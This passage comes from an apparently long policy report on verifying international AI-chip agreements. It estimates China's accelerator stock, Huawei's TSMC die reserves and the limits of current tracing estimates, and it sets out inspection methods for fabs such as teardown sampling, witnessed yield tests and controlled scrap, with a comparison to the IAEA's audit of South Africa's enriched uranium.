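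BIS tightened the rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved list. The same regulation requires licences for most advanced AI chips going to Singapore and Malaysia, the two countries Warren had named as possible diversion routes. Within days, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026).

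The paperwork is the most useful part of the foundry rule for a verifier. Warren's letter refers to forms for vetting chip designers and quarterly reports that foundries must send to BIS. A verifier could use these and the foundries' order books to look for designers whose orders are too large for their known business. Huawei got its dies before 2025, and the records would not cover orders from that period.

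### Die banks as a hidden reserve

If all the dies from TSMC went into 910Cs, and 75% of the packages worked, they would add between 600,000 and 870,000 H100-equivalents to China's stock. That is about as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the accelerators smuggled into the country. A count of wafers at Chinese fabs would not have included any of these dies, and TSMC's records would have listed them under Sophgo's name.

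Some of the dies may still be in storage. The Decoder, summarising the September 2025 report by Patel and colleagues, says that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 drew on a stockpile of more than 2.9 million dies, which would run out within nine months. How many were left at the end of 2025 depends on how many dies SMIC was making at the same time, which outsiders don't know.

The possible range is wide. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei finished 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. If those figures are right, the 2024 accelerators were all 910Bs with one die, the 2025 ones were all 910Cs with two, and a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.8 million dies from all sources. The table shows what would remain of 2.9 million TSMC dies.

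| Share of the dies used that came from TSMC | TSMC dies left at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents they could still make |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80,000 | 23,000 |
| 75% | 780,000 | 235,000 |
| 50% | 1.5 million | 450,000 |

Huawei has probably packaged many of the remaining dies since then, but any other die bank would pose the same problem for an agreement signed several years from now. The dies need no power and give off no heat. A bank of 1.5 million, each about 26 millimetres across, would cover roughly 1,000 square metres if laid edge to edge, but would fit in a single shipping container if stacked in trays. It would be far easier to hide than a data centre that could use the finished chips.

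A state with stockpiled dies, a supply of memory and a packaging line could therefore declare every accelerator it had on the first day, submit its fabs to perfect monitoring from then on, and still produce hundreds of thousands of accelerators that the fab inspectors never counted. An agreement would have to require the state to declare loose dies and uncut wafers as well as finished chips, and inspectors would have to count them.

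The date printed on a package shows when the accelerator was assembled, not when the foundry made the die. Markings on the die may give the year of the design, but that is only the earliest possible date of manufacture. A foreign foundry can narrow down the date from its shipping records, but for a domestic die the verifier would have to rely on the state's own fab.

### Using random teardowns to check a declaration

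Under an agreement, inspectors could choose which chips to examine. The state would declare how many accelerators of each model it had and who made the dies and memory in them. Inspectors would draw serial numbers at random from the full list, collect the matching accelerators and send them to a laboratory that both sides trusted.

If the state declares that an accelerator model contains no foreign dies, the laboratory can disprove the declaration by finding one. If 5% of the accelerators contain foreign dies, 59 teardowns give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the laboratory needs 299 teardowns for the same chance. The number hardly depends on how many accelerators the state has, as long as the stock is much larger than the sample.

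Checking a declared mix of foreign and domestic dies takes more teardowns, but it can reveal false production records. Suppose a state declares a million accelerators with two dies each, 300,000 with foreign dies and 700,000 with domestic ones. Its fabs report making 1.4 million dies for the domestic group. The laboratory takes apart 400 accelerators and finds foreign dies in 80, or 20%. Allowing for a sampling error of about 4 percentage points, between 760,000 and 840,000 of the accelerators must contain domestic dies. Those would need at least 1.52 million dies, so the fabs made at least 120,000 more than they reported.

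The laboratory could also find too many foreign dies to match the state's declaration. That would mean a foreign foundry had supplied undeclared dies, perhaps through another intermediary like Sophgo, and the verifier could ask the foundry to search its files for the design.

With a complete count from the foundry, inspectors could also look for missing dies. If TSMC had made 2.9 million and inspectors estimated from the sample that declared accelerators contained 2 million, 900,000 would be unaccounted for. At a 75% packaging yield, failed packages would explain about 670,000 of them. The other 230,000 could be in a die bank or in hidden accelerators, or they could also have been lost in packaging if the true yield was 69%. Requiring the state to keep its failed packages would let inspectors check future losses, but Huawei may already have thrown away its failed packages from 2024 and 2025.

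All these calculations require a random sample. Accelerators from one batch tend to contain dies from the same few wafers, so 400 from a single warehouse would provide much less evidence than 400 spread over every model, year and owner. The sample would also cover only declared accelerators. If the state put all its foreign dies into undeclared ones, the laboratory would find none, and only the foundry's count could show that those dies existed.

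Teardowns destroy the chips, but 400 out of a million is a small loss. China may worry more about exposing Huawei's designs. The laboratory could limit this by reporting only the maker of each component, and competitors can already buy detailed analyses of the Ascend 910B and 910C from TechInsights. The concern would be stronger for chips that Huawei has not put on the market.

The method becomes less useful as foreign dies disappear from new chips. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to depend much more on SMIC than the 910C did. A teardown of a 950 might confirm that SMIC made the dies, but the records of how many it made would be in China. Inspectors could still take reference dies from every declared fab and look for samples that match none of them. That might reveal an undeclared fab using a new process, but one that closely copied SMIC's process would probably go undetected.

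Foreign memory may remain traceable for longer. Stan (2026) reports in *HBM smuggling* that foreign HBM was still reaching China in November 2026, through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors, and that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM. A laboratory could identify the memory's maker, which might then be able to trace the first buyer. But if customers supply the memory, two accelerators of the same model could contain stacks from different sources, and Huawei might not know where all of them came from.

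## Estimating the chips a producing state already holds

Inspectors who start monitoring a fab today learn nothing about the chips it has already made. Those chips are part of the opening stock, *S*, and an error in *S* carries over into the balance for every later year. Koopmanschap and Barten note, however, that if an agreement brings every new chip under monitoring, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

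Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement conduct that search, using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers. In a producing state, the government under suspicion would run the domestic part of the search.

For China, ChinaTalk has published the most detailed count of what there is to find. At the end of 2025, it looked like this:

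| Origin | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 2.0 million | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | Not given | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Huawei | 1.25 million | 701,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million, with the row below |
| Nine other Chinese designers | 1.2 million | 204,000 | See above |
| Total | Over 4.4 million | 1.8 million | Not given |

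(ChinaTalk's headline figure of 2.8 million also includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, which should be counted in other countries' stocks.) The count assumes that every chip still works. The lower ends of the intervals add up to 1.1 million and the upper ends to 3 million, though the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

Chinese companies probably made another 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so an agreement that began now would start with a stock of roughly 2.9 million. If the verifier knew that number only to within 20%, its estimate could be off by 580,000, or about half a year of Chinese production, even if it counted every later chip.

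### Legal imports

Legal imports are the best-documented part of the stock, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

| Model | When China could legally buy it | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
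| Nvidia H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The A100 row is the least certain because Nvidia sold that model worldwide, and outsiders have to guess China's share. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, to stay within American export limits. Nearly all of them should therefore be there, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China. Nvidia's own delivery lists would settle most of these questions.

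H100-equivalents are a poor measure of what an H20 can do. The chip has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance but a lot of memory bandwidth, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. If an agreement restricted running models, 1.5 million H20s would matter much more than the table suggests.

In 2026 the United States began to license sales of a far stronger chip, the H200, which has the same arithmetic rating as the H100. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies now have that many, and that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family products in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, those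 sales would amount to about 80,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without explaining why.

A much larger number, about 600,000 H200s, are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the same assumed price they would be worth $18 billion, so the $2.4 billion can't include most of them. Together they have more computing capacity than all the chips China legally imported from 2020 to 2025.

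Whether those 600,000 chips belong in China's opening stock depends on how the agreement treats Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own customs service. If the agreement counted only the mainland, China could make an accurate opening declaration while keeping a third of its legal stock in Hong Kong. Chinese companies may also hold H200s further away. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, writes that each approved company's American allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

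### Records of Chinese-made chips

The most detailed evidence about the chips China made itself is in the fabs. A modern fab's control software logs each batch of wafers at every step, and its electrical testers store a map of the working and faulty dies on each wafer. With several years of these files, a verifier could count the working Ascend dies that SMIC produced without guessing the yield. The packaging plants' logs would then show how many of those dies became accelerators.

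Old logs are better evidence than a new declaration, because the engineers who kept them needed accurate numbers to run the fab. But a state could rewrite them during months of negotiations. The false version would have to agree with the testers' files, the maintenance records, the purchases of blank wafers and the deliveries to packaging plants. Forging all that by hand would take a huge amount of work, though capable AI models probably make it much easier. As a precaution, every fab could hand over a cryptographic hash of its logs at the start of the talks. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code, so this would expose later changes to the logs but not forgeries made before the hash was computed.

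Buyers' accounts are a second check. An accelerator that Huawei sold to Tencent in 2024 should appear in Huawei's invoices, in Tencent's list of assets and in both companies' tax filings. Some smaller chip designers also plan to list their shares, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to reveal more about shipments. A company looking for investors wants its sales to look high, so its prospectus is a useful check on a state that wants its chip stock to look low. Accounts are much weaker evidence for sales to the army or to a state-owned company, which is where a state would probably hide its chips, because the government could have both the buyer's and the seller's books changed.

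Serial numbers could provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's books. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks, and came much closer to the truth than ordinary intelligence reports did. If a company numbers its chips 1, 2, 3 and so on, and inspectors read *k* of the numbers at random, the highest of which is *m*, then a good estimate of how many chips exist is

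*N* ≈ *m*(1 + 1/*k*) − 1

Suppose a state declares a million accelerators of one model, and the highest serial number among 400 sampled chips is 1,246,000. The estimated total is about 1,249,000, so roughly a quarter of a million chips are missing from the declaration. A state that cheated carefully would hide its newest chips, so that the visible serial numbers stopped at a million. The method also fails if the manufacturer never numbered its chips in order.

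Finally, inspectors can count the chips in data centres, which gives a minimum. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also treat public data on Chinese computing systems as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country is opaque. Inspectors would also have to visit warehouses and server factories to find chips that have not been installed. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were installed.

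A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 delivers about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so the total is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if it was measured in 16-bit and 800,000 if it was measured in 8-bit. The first would be close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, and the second would be less than half of it. A declaration in petaflops would be nearly useless to a verifier unless it also included the precision and a list of the chips.

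### The million-chip bound

Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ceiling of a million hidden chips seems to use no Chinese records. Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that further work will trace all but about a million of these 4.5 million chips.

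The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. It cites Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database, which measures computing capacity, and Epoch AI has written that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world's total. The Chinese figure also can't be a number of chips, since Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s alone. The difference matters to inspectors because a million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s or two million Ascend 950s.

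The figures are also almost a year old. The computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the world's total would have reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. If the share without a named owner stayed the same, the amount without one would have grown from 4.5 million to 9 million.

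Epoch AI estimated each big customer's share of Nvidia's revenue from analysts' reports and capital spending, then converted the result into chips. It did not match serial numbers to buildings, so "traced" is a loose term here too. The 15.7 million appears to consist of the 71% owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, plus about 850,000 at the cloud provider CoreWeave and 550,000 at the AI developer xAI. If the first five companies really owned 66%, another million H100-equivalents would have no known owner.

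Some errors cancel out. Epoch AI estimates Google's own accelerators at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the whole bound. But Epoch AI assigns all of them to Google, so an error in their number changes the total and the traced amount equally and doesn't affect the remainder. Errors about who bought Nvidia's chips don't cancel in this way.

The million is a plausible judgement about how much more tracing researchers could do. Epoch AI thinks the unnamed owners are mostly dozens of smaller cloud companies, along with government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories, many of which would identify themselves if asked. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. The chips with unnamed owners also include those smuggled into China.

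For a producing state, the subtraction has a deeper problem. If *T* is the estimated total and *K* the amount with known owners, the bound is

*U* = *T* − *K*

The bound holds only if *T* includes every chip in existence. For foreign chips it nearly does, since the designers sold them and reported the revenue. For Chinese chips, *T* relies on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production. If Huawei secretly made another 500,000 H100-equivalents, *T* would omit them, and *U* would stay at a million when the true limit was 1.5 million.

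China's share of 1.12 million H100-equivalents seems to consist of about 400,000 from legal Nvidia chips, 20,000 from AMD and 700,000 from Huawei, so more than 60% of it depends on an outside estimate of Huawei's output. Epoch AI's ownership data also covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. The total therefore omits 1.2 million chips from nine other Chinese designers, although those companies weren't hiding them.

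A newer Epoch AI database, based on customs records and domestic production, puts about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 in China, compared with just over 5% in the ownership data. Adding Epoch's median for smuggling and ChinaTalk's figure for the nine designers to the 1.12 million also gives about 10%. The customs data may run to a later date, so the close match could be partly luck. Still, the ownership data probably left out roughly half of China's AI compute, for known reasons.

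The million is therefore a loose but meaningful limit on how many foreign chips could be hidden anywhere in the world. It doesn't cover chips that China made itself, and only China's production history can limit how many of those could be hidden.

### South Africa's uranium

The IAEA once had to check a production history of this kind, and it accepted the result. South Africa had made its own highly enriched uranium, so no foreign supplier's records could confirm how much there was. A pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, began producing it in 1978 and closed in early 1990. The government built six nuclear bombs with it, then dismantled them, melted down the uranium and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That September, the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete.

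Inspectors began work in November 1991. They had to measure the declared uranium and work out whether the plant could have produced more, and the second task was harder. South Africa opened the plant's operating and accounting records, some well over a decade old, and the inspectors used them to reconstruct what had gone in and come out. Three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, described the method in the agency's *Bulletin* in 1995.

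They had a law of physics to help them. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, without creating or destroying any. So, apart from losses,

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

At first the two sides did not match. The waste, known as depleted uranium, is a likely source of error because there is so much of it. If a plant has 95 tonnes of waste and its records misstate the share of uranium-235 by 0.03 percentage points, the error is about 29 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, so a small mistake about the waste could make it look as if a bomb's worth of uranium-235 were missing, or hide a real loss of that size.

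In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. For the previous sixteen months, the country had let inspectors examine its uranium without telling them that the uranium had once been in bombs. The IAEA then added weapons specialists to the team. They audited the records of the dismantling, visited the sites involved, and watched workers disable two shafts that had been dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests. The government had already destroyed the bombs' design documents, so the inspectors could not check that part of the history against written records.

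The agency reported its findings in September 1993, almost two years after the first inspection. It found the uranium balance consistent with the declared production, given the normal uncertainties in such old data, and had seen no sign that the inventory was incomplete. It did not claim that the discrepancy was zero or that inspectors had proved the inventory complete, and it planned to keep visiting. The agency seems not to have reached its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, until around 2010, after South Africa had accepted a stronger inspection agreement.

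The inspections in South Africa would not have worked without the government's cooperation. South Africa had given up its bombs before the inspectors came and wanted the world to believe it. It invited them to see any site connected with the old programme and supplied people who could explain the records. North Korea limited what inspectors could see. In 1992 the IAEA found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match the samples inspectors had taken. The agency asked to visit two more sites, but North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors knew that the declaration was wrong but could not establish how much plutonium was missing from it.

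China would be a harder case than South Africa even if it cooperated. South Africa had to explain one small plant, at Valindaba, which had closed. China has many fabs, which are still running and make phone chips on the same lines as accelerators. Inspectors could also return to Valindaba's waste and measure it again. A fab's records have to balance too, since each die on a wafer either works or doesn't, but a fab has little reason to keep faulty dies from 2023. If its logs showed a 30% yield and the true yield was 40%, there would be a third more working chips than recorded, and there might be no scrap left to show it. Keeping scrap from now on would help only with future production.

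### How quickly an unverified stock loses importance

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a hidden stock of it stays dangerous indefinitely. Chips fail, and newer ones outperform them. Suppose a state hides 500,000 H100-equivalents and 5% of all chips fail each year. After *t* years the hidden stock is

*H*(*t*) = 500,000 × 0.95ᵗ

The table compares it with two known stocks, both starting at their end-2025 levels. The world's stock starts at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and sales grow 2.5-fold a year. China's stock starts at 1.8 million and gains 1.1 million in the first year, after which production grows 50% a year.

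| Years | Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Relative to the world's known stock | Relative to China's known stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 1 | 475,000 | 1.0% | 17% |
| 2 | 451,000 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 429,000 | 0.1% | 7% |

Nearly all of the decline comes from growth in the known stock. At a failure rate of 5% a year, only a seventh of the hidden chips fail in three years, and that rate may be too high, since Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. A state could also leave its hidden chips switched off, which should make them last longer, or keep some as spares.

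An agreement that limited AI chips would slow or stop the decline in the hidden stock's share of the world's total. If all production ended and every chip failed at the same rate, that share would stay at 2.5%. If the parties also destroyed some of their declared chips, it would rise. An error in the estimate of the opening stock would therefore matter for longest under the agreements that depend most on that estimate.

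A falling share is also little reassurance if the agreement sets an absolute limit. At a failure rate of 5% a year, a hidden stock of 500,000 would take about 200 years to shrink to the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites. Their draft would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s, running in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their rated speed, could reach that in about two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model requires. If so, a hidden stock could become more useful each year even as its chips wear out.

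## Counting output at a declared fab

After the opening count, the verifier has to keep track of the chips that a state goes on making. For logic dies, that means measuring output at every fab the state has declared. The number of working dies, *G*, is the product of three numbers:

*G* = *W* × *d* × *Y*

*W* is the number of wafers the fab finishes, *d* is the number of complete dies on each wafer, and *Y* is the yield. Inspectors can count wafers, and the size of the die determines *d*. The yield is harder to check because it comes from a test that the fab runs itself.

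### Following a wafer through the fab

A fab buys blank wafers from specialist makers, most of them in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, although China now has its own. Each wafer usually has an identifying code engraved near its edge. The makers' sales records give only a loose upper limit on a fab's output. Fabs use many blank wafers to test their machines, and can polish some of those and reuse them. The same kind of blank is also used for both phone chips and AI chips.

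The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it through a photomask, a glass plate that carries the design of one layer. A 7 nm-class chip needs several dozen masks. Each set works for only one chip design, so an inventory of masks shows which chips a fab is equipped to make, but not how many, since one set can print many thousands of wafers.

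The lithography machine covers the wafer by printing one rectangle at a time, each at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²). Only one 665 mm² die, the size used in Huawei's Ascend 910C, fits in each rectangle, so 80 exposures through one mask mean 80 dies. The machine logs which mask it used on which wafer, so lithography is the earliest step at which inspectors could count AI dies separately from phone dies. The total would be slightly too high because fabs reprint misaligned layers and machines print incomplete dies at the wafer's edge.

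Once the wafer's last layer is finished, fine needles touch the contacts of every die to test it, and a computer records which dies work. A technician then sticks the wafer to a film and saws it into dies. A machine picks the good dies off the film and leaves the bad ones behind. Often a packaging plant does the sawing, in which case the fab ships whole wafers in boxes of up to 25 and sends the test results separately.

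| Step | What inspectors can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer purchases | The most wafers the fab could have started | Test wafers, reused wafers and phone chips |
| Photomasks | Which designs the fab can print | One set prints many thousands of wafers |
| Lithography exposures | How many dies of each design the fab printed | The fab controls the machine's logs |
| Wafer test | How many dies work | The fab writes the test program |
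| Dicing | How many dies somebody took from each wafer | It often happens at another plant |
| Shipping | How many wafers or dies left | Dies are small and easy to conceal |

Wafers started in one period finish in the next, so inspectors also need a balance for the fab itself:

finished wafers = in progress at the start + started − scrapped − in progress at the end

A fab that makes 50,000 AI wafers a year, each taking three months, has about 12,500 in progress at any time. At 80 dies per wafer and a yield of 45%, those wafers will produce 450,000 good dies, enough for 225,000 accelerators with two dies each. Inspectors would first have to read the code on every wafer already in the building, because if they counted only newly started wafers, the state could finish the others without recording them.

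### Instruments, purchases, gates and hidden rooms

The most detailed published plan for monitoring a fab seems to be an appendix in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker wrote it two years before the RAND paper that set out the four checks. He borrows most of the methods from nuclear inspection to show that a reliable system could consist mainly of measures that states have already accepted elsewhere. He states that the plan is not a policy recommendation.

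A declared fab could make undeclared chips in two ways. It could report its machines truthfully but understate what they produce, or it could run machines that it has not declared. Against understated production, Baker proposes three measures:

- **Instruments on the machines.** Inspectors install meters on the chipmaking machines, or on their power supplies, to measure how much they produce.
- **Monitoring of purchases.** Inspectors look for materials that the fab bought but did not declare.
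- **Monitoring of the gates.** Inspectors watch everything that leaves the site, around the clock, for undeclared chips.

Instruments installed in the fab would give the most direct count. A reader on each lithography machine could record the code on every mask and wafer, making the fab's logs unnecessary. A power meter would be less informative, since a machine draws similar power whether it is printing AI dies or phone dies.

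Purchase records are most useful when the seller is abroad. If SMIC still depends on a material that only one foreign company makes, that company's sales would be a rare outside record of Chinese production, because each wafer uses a fairly predictable amount. The record would lose its value if SMIC stockpiled the material or found a Chinese substitute.

To find undeclared machines, inspectors would search the fab and compare the building with its declared design to check for secret rooms. The gate monitors would also check for incoming machines and parts. A lithography machine is hard to hide in a spare room because it is large and needs very clean air and a floor that hardly vibrates. A state would more likely declare the machine but describe it as broken or reserved for older chips. An instrument that recorded every exposure would reveal this.

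Baker judges that a combination of measures, including the machine instruments, could detect any attempted violation with a probability of at least 90%. Baker bases this judgment on how similar methods have performed in nuclear inspections, and nobody has tried the measures in a fab. The inspection workload looks manageable, since TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs and the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year.

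The appendix treats a fab's production level as something an instrument can read directly. It does not discuss yield, and even an exact wafer count would not show how many dies work.

### What other proposals leave open

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would track chip production, but only three would inspect fabs. They consider tracking every chip from the fab to a monitored data centre technically sufficient to control new production. They rely on the industry being concentrated in TSMC and a few other companies, and they do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. China's fabs are not part of that group, and those obstacles would be greatest there.

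Inspectors can quickly estimate a fab's capacity without production records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) suggests using the fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to limit how many chips it could have made. Suppose a machine prints a layer on 250 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year, and each wafer needs 40 such layers. One machine could then handle 50,000 wafers a year, and fifteen could handle 750,000, which is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below in 2026. If the state declared 50,000 AI wafers, the limit would be fifteen times the declared number, so the method can only expose implausible declarations.

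Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors use cameras, employee interviews, inventory audits and records that trace each component through the supply chain. They think monitoring production is easier than finding existing chips, because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips, or to check that a fab makes only authorised designs, but doesn't describe how to do either.

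In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call monitoring of the chip supply chain important for many agreements and refer readers to other publications for the details. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would legally require monitoring from fabrication until each chip is in a declared data centre. It would also let the agreement's leading members cap annual production, so the count would determine whether a state was in violation. But the draft leaves the definitions of "AI chip" and "production facility", and all the monitoring methods, to an unwritten annex.

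| Proposal | What inspectors would do at a fab | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Fit instruments, check purchases, watch the gates, look for hidden machines and rooms | Which machines need instruments, and how to check the yield |
| Wasil and colleagues | Estimate capacity, and examine a sample of chips during production | How much of the capacity goes to AI chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Use cameras, interviews and inventory audits | Which objects to count, and at which step |
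| Harack and colleagues | Monitor key points such as fabrication | Nearly all the methods of counting |
| Scher and colleagues | Track every new AI chip from fabrication onward | Definitions and methods |

### How much a false yield can hide

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm². If *D* is the wafer's diameter and *A* the area of a die, a standard approximation is

*d* ≈ π*D*²/(4*A*) − π*D*/√(2*A*)

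The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, which gives 106. The second subtracts about 26 dies that the wafer's round edge cuts off, leaving about 80 per wafer. A fab that finishes 50,000 wafers a year therefore prints about 4 million dies.

Suppose the state declares a yield of 40% and the true yield is 45%:

| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Dies printed | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
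| Yield | 40% | 45% |
| Good dies | 1,600,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Accelerators with two dies each | 800,000 | 900,000 |

The state has 200,000 good dies that it did not report, enough for 100,000 accelerators. If these were Ascend 910Cs, they would add 80,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 60,000 if a quarter of them failed in packaging. Either amount is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to conceal in a single facility. Each percentage point of yield corresponds to 20,000 accelerators before packaging losses.

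To get the same 200,000 dies by hiding wafers, the fab would have to leave about 5,600 wafers out of its accounts, or 15 a day. Inspectors would have many chances to notice, because each wafer would need a blank from a supplier, dozens of trips through the lithography machines and a way out of the building. To understate the yield, the fab would only have to record four working dies on each wafer as failures, reporting 32 good dies instead of 36. The wafer count, mask inventory and exposure logs would all be correct.

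A yield of 40% would also look reasonable. Public estimates for SMIC are too rough to rule it out, and yields change as engineers fix problems, so inspectors couldn't assume that last year's yield still applied.

The standard for a "good" die can also vary. AI dies contain many copies of the same processing block, and designers expect some to be faulty. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 such blocks, and the main version of the product uses 132. A state could set a strict standard for its declared accelerators, record every die that falls short as a failure, and use the better failures in hidden accelerators. An agreement would have to count any die that could do useful AI work, even if the manufacturer would not sell it.

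### Witnessed tests and controlled scrap

Inspectors could check the yield by choosing wafers at random from each week's output and having the fab retest them while they watch. To allow this, the fab would report the test results for each wafer, then hold the wafer for a week before shipping it. Baker suggests a similar holding period, modelled on an IAEA practice, for chips in data centres and warehouses, so that the owner can't avoid an inspection by claiming to have just shipped the chips.

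The precision depends mainly on the number of wafers, because dies on the same wafer tend to fail for the same reasons. If the yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of *s*, and inspectors witness *n* tests, the 95% margin of error for the average is about

±1.96 × *s*/√*n*

If wafer yields have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, testing 400 wafers gives a margin of error of about one point. That is eight wafers a week out of nearly a thousand, and inspectors could easily distinguish a 40% yield from a 45% one. But one point is still 20,000 accelerators, and halving the margin would take four times as many tests. Since the fab tests every wafer anyway, inspectors would do better to record all the results and use the witnessed tests to check that the recording is honest.

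The fab could still write a test program that fails good dies. To catch this, inspectors could take dies from the reject pile and have an independent laboratory test them. In the example, 200,000 of the 2.4 million declared rejects, or one in twelve, work. A random sample of 35 rejects would have a 95% chance of including at least one working die.

If the state has already removed the good dies from the pile, the laboratory will find nothing wrong, but the pile will be too small. Every die that the fab prints has to end up among the declared good dies or in the scrap. With 4 million printed and 1.6 million declared good, inspectors should receive 2.4 million rejects. If they receive 2.2 million, 200,000 are missing, whatever the yield was. **Controlled scrap thus replaces an estimate of the yield with a count of objects.**

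Rejects are easiest to count while they are still on the film. After a machine picks off the good dies, the rejects stay in their original positions, with a gap wherever a die was removed. A camera could count the gaps. In the example, each wafer should have 32 gaps but would have 36. If a packaging plant does the sawing, inspectors would have to seal the wafer boxes at the fab and check the film at the plant.

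A state could fill the extra gaps with blank pieces of silicon or dies from a ruined wafer. Inspectors would need to examine a sample under a microscope and compare the wafer's code with the exposure records. The rejects would be easy to store, since 2.4 million of them would weigh only about three tonnes, and inspectors could watch the fab crush them after each check. Engineers need some failed dies to find out what went wrong, so the agreement would have to let them borrow a limited number and return the remains.

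### Phone chips on the same lines

The same machines print AI dies and phone processors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but say the chips are easy to tell apart, because AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory doesn't help inside a fab, because it hasn't been attached yet, but die size does. A wafer holds about 80 AI dies of 665 mm² or about 460 phone chips of 137 mm², and the difference is visible to the naked eye.

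Inspectors would also have to monitor the phone wafers, which is a harder problem. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month, or 720,000 a year. If SMIC secretly printed AI dies on 1% of them and recorded them as phone wafers, those 7,200 wafers would give about 259,000 good dies at a 45% yield, enough for 130,000 accelerators. Inspectors who monitored only the declared AI wafers would miss all of these accelerators, which is more than came from the false yield in the earlier example.

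A low-resolution camera at the end of the line could measure the spacing of the dies on every wafer without recording their circuits. The state might respond by splitting its accelerators into many small dies the size of phone chips. These would be harder to package, but their spacing would no longer distinguish them from phone chips, so inspectors would also have to examine a random sample of supposed phone dies. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking samples partway through production to check a chip's features, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that designs or teardowns can reveal a chip's performance. Both ideas would work here, but they would expose some of the designs of phone companies that have nothing to do with AI.

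### Trade secrets

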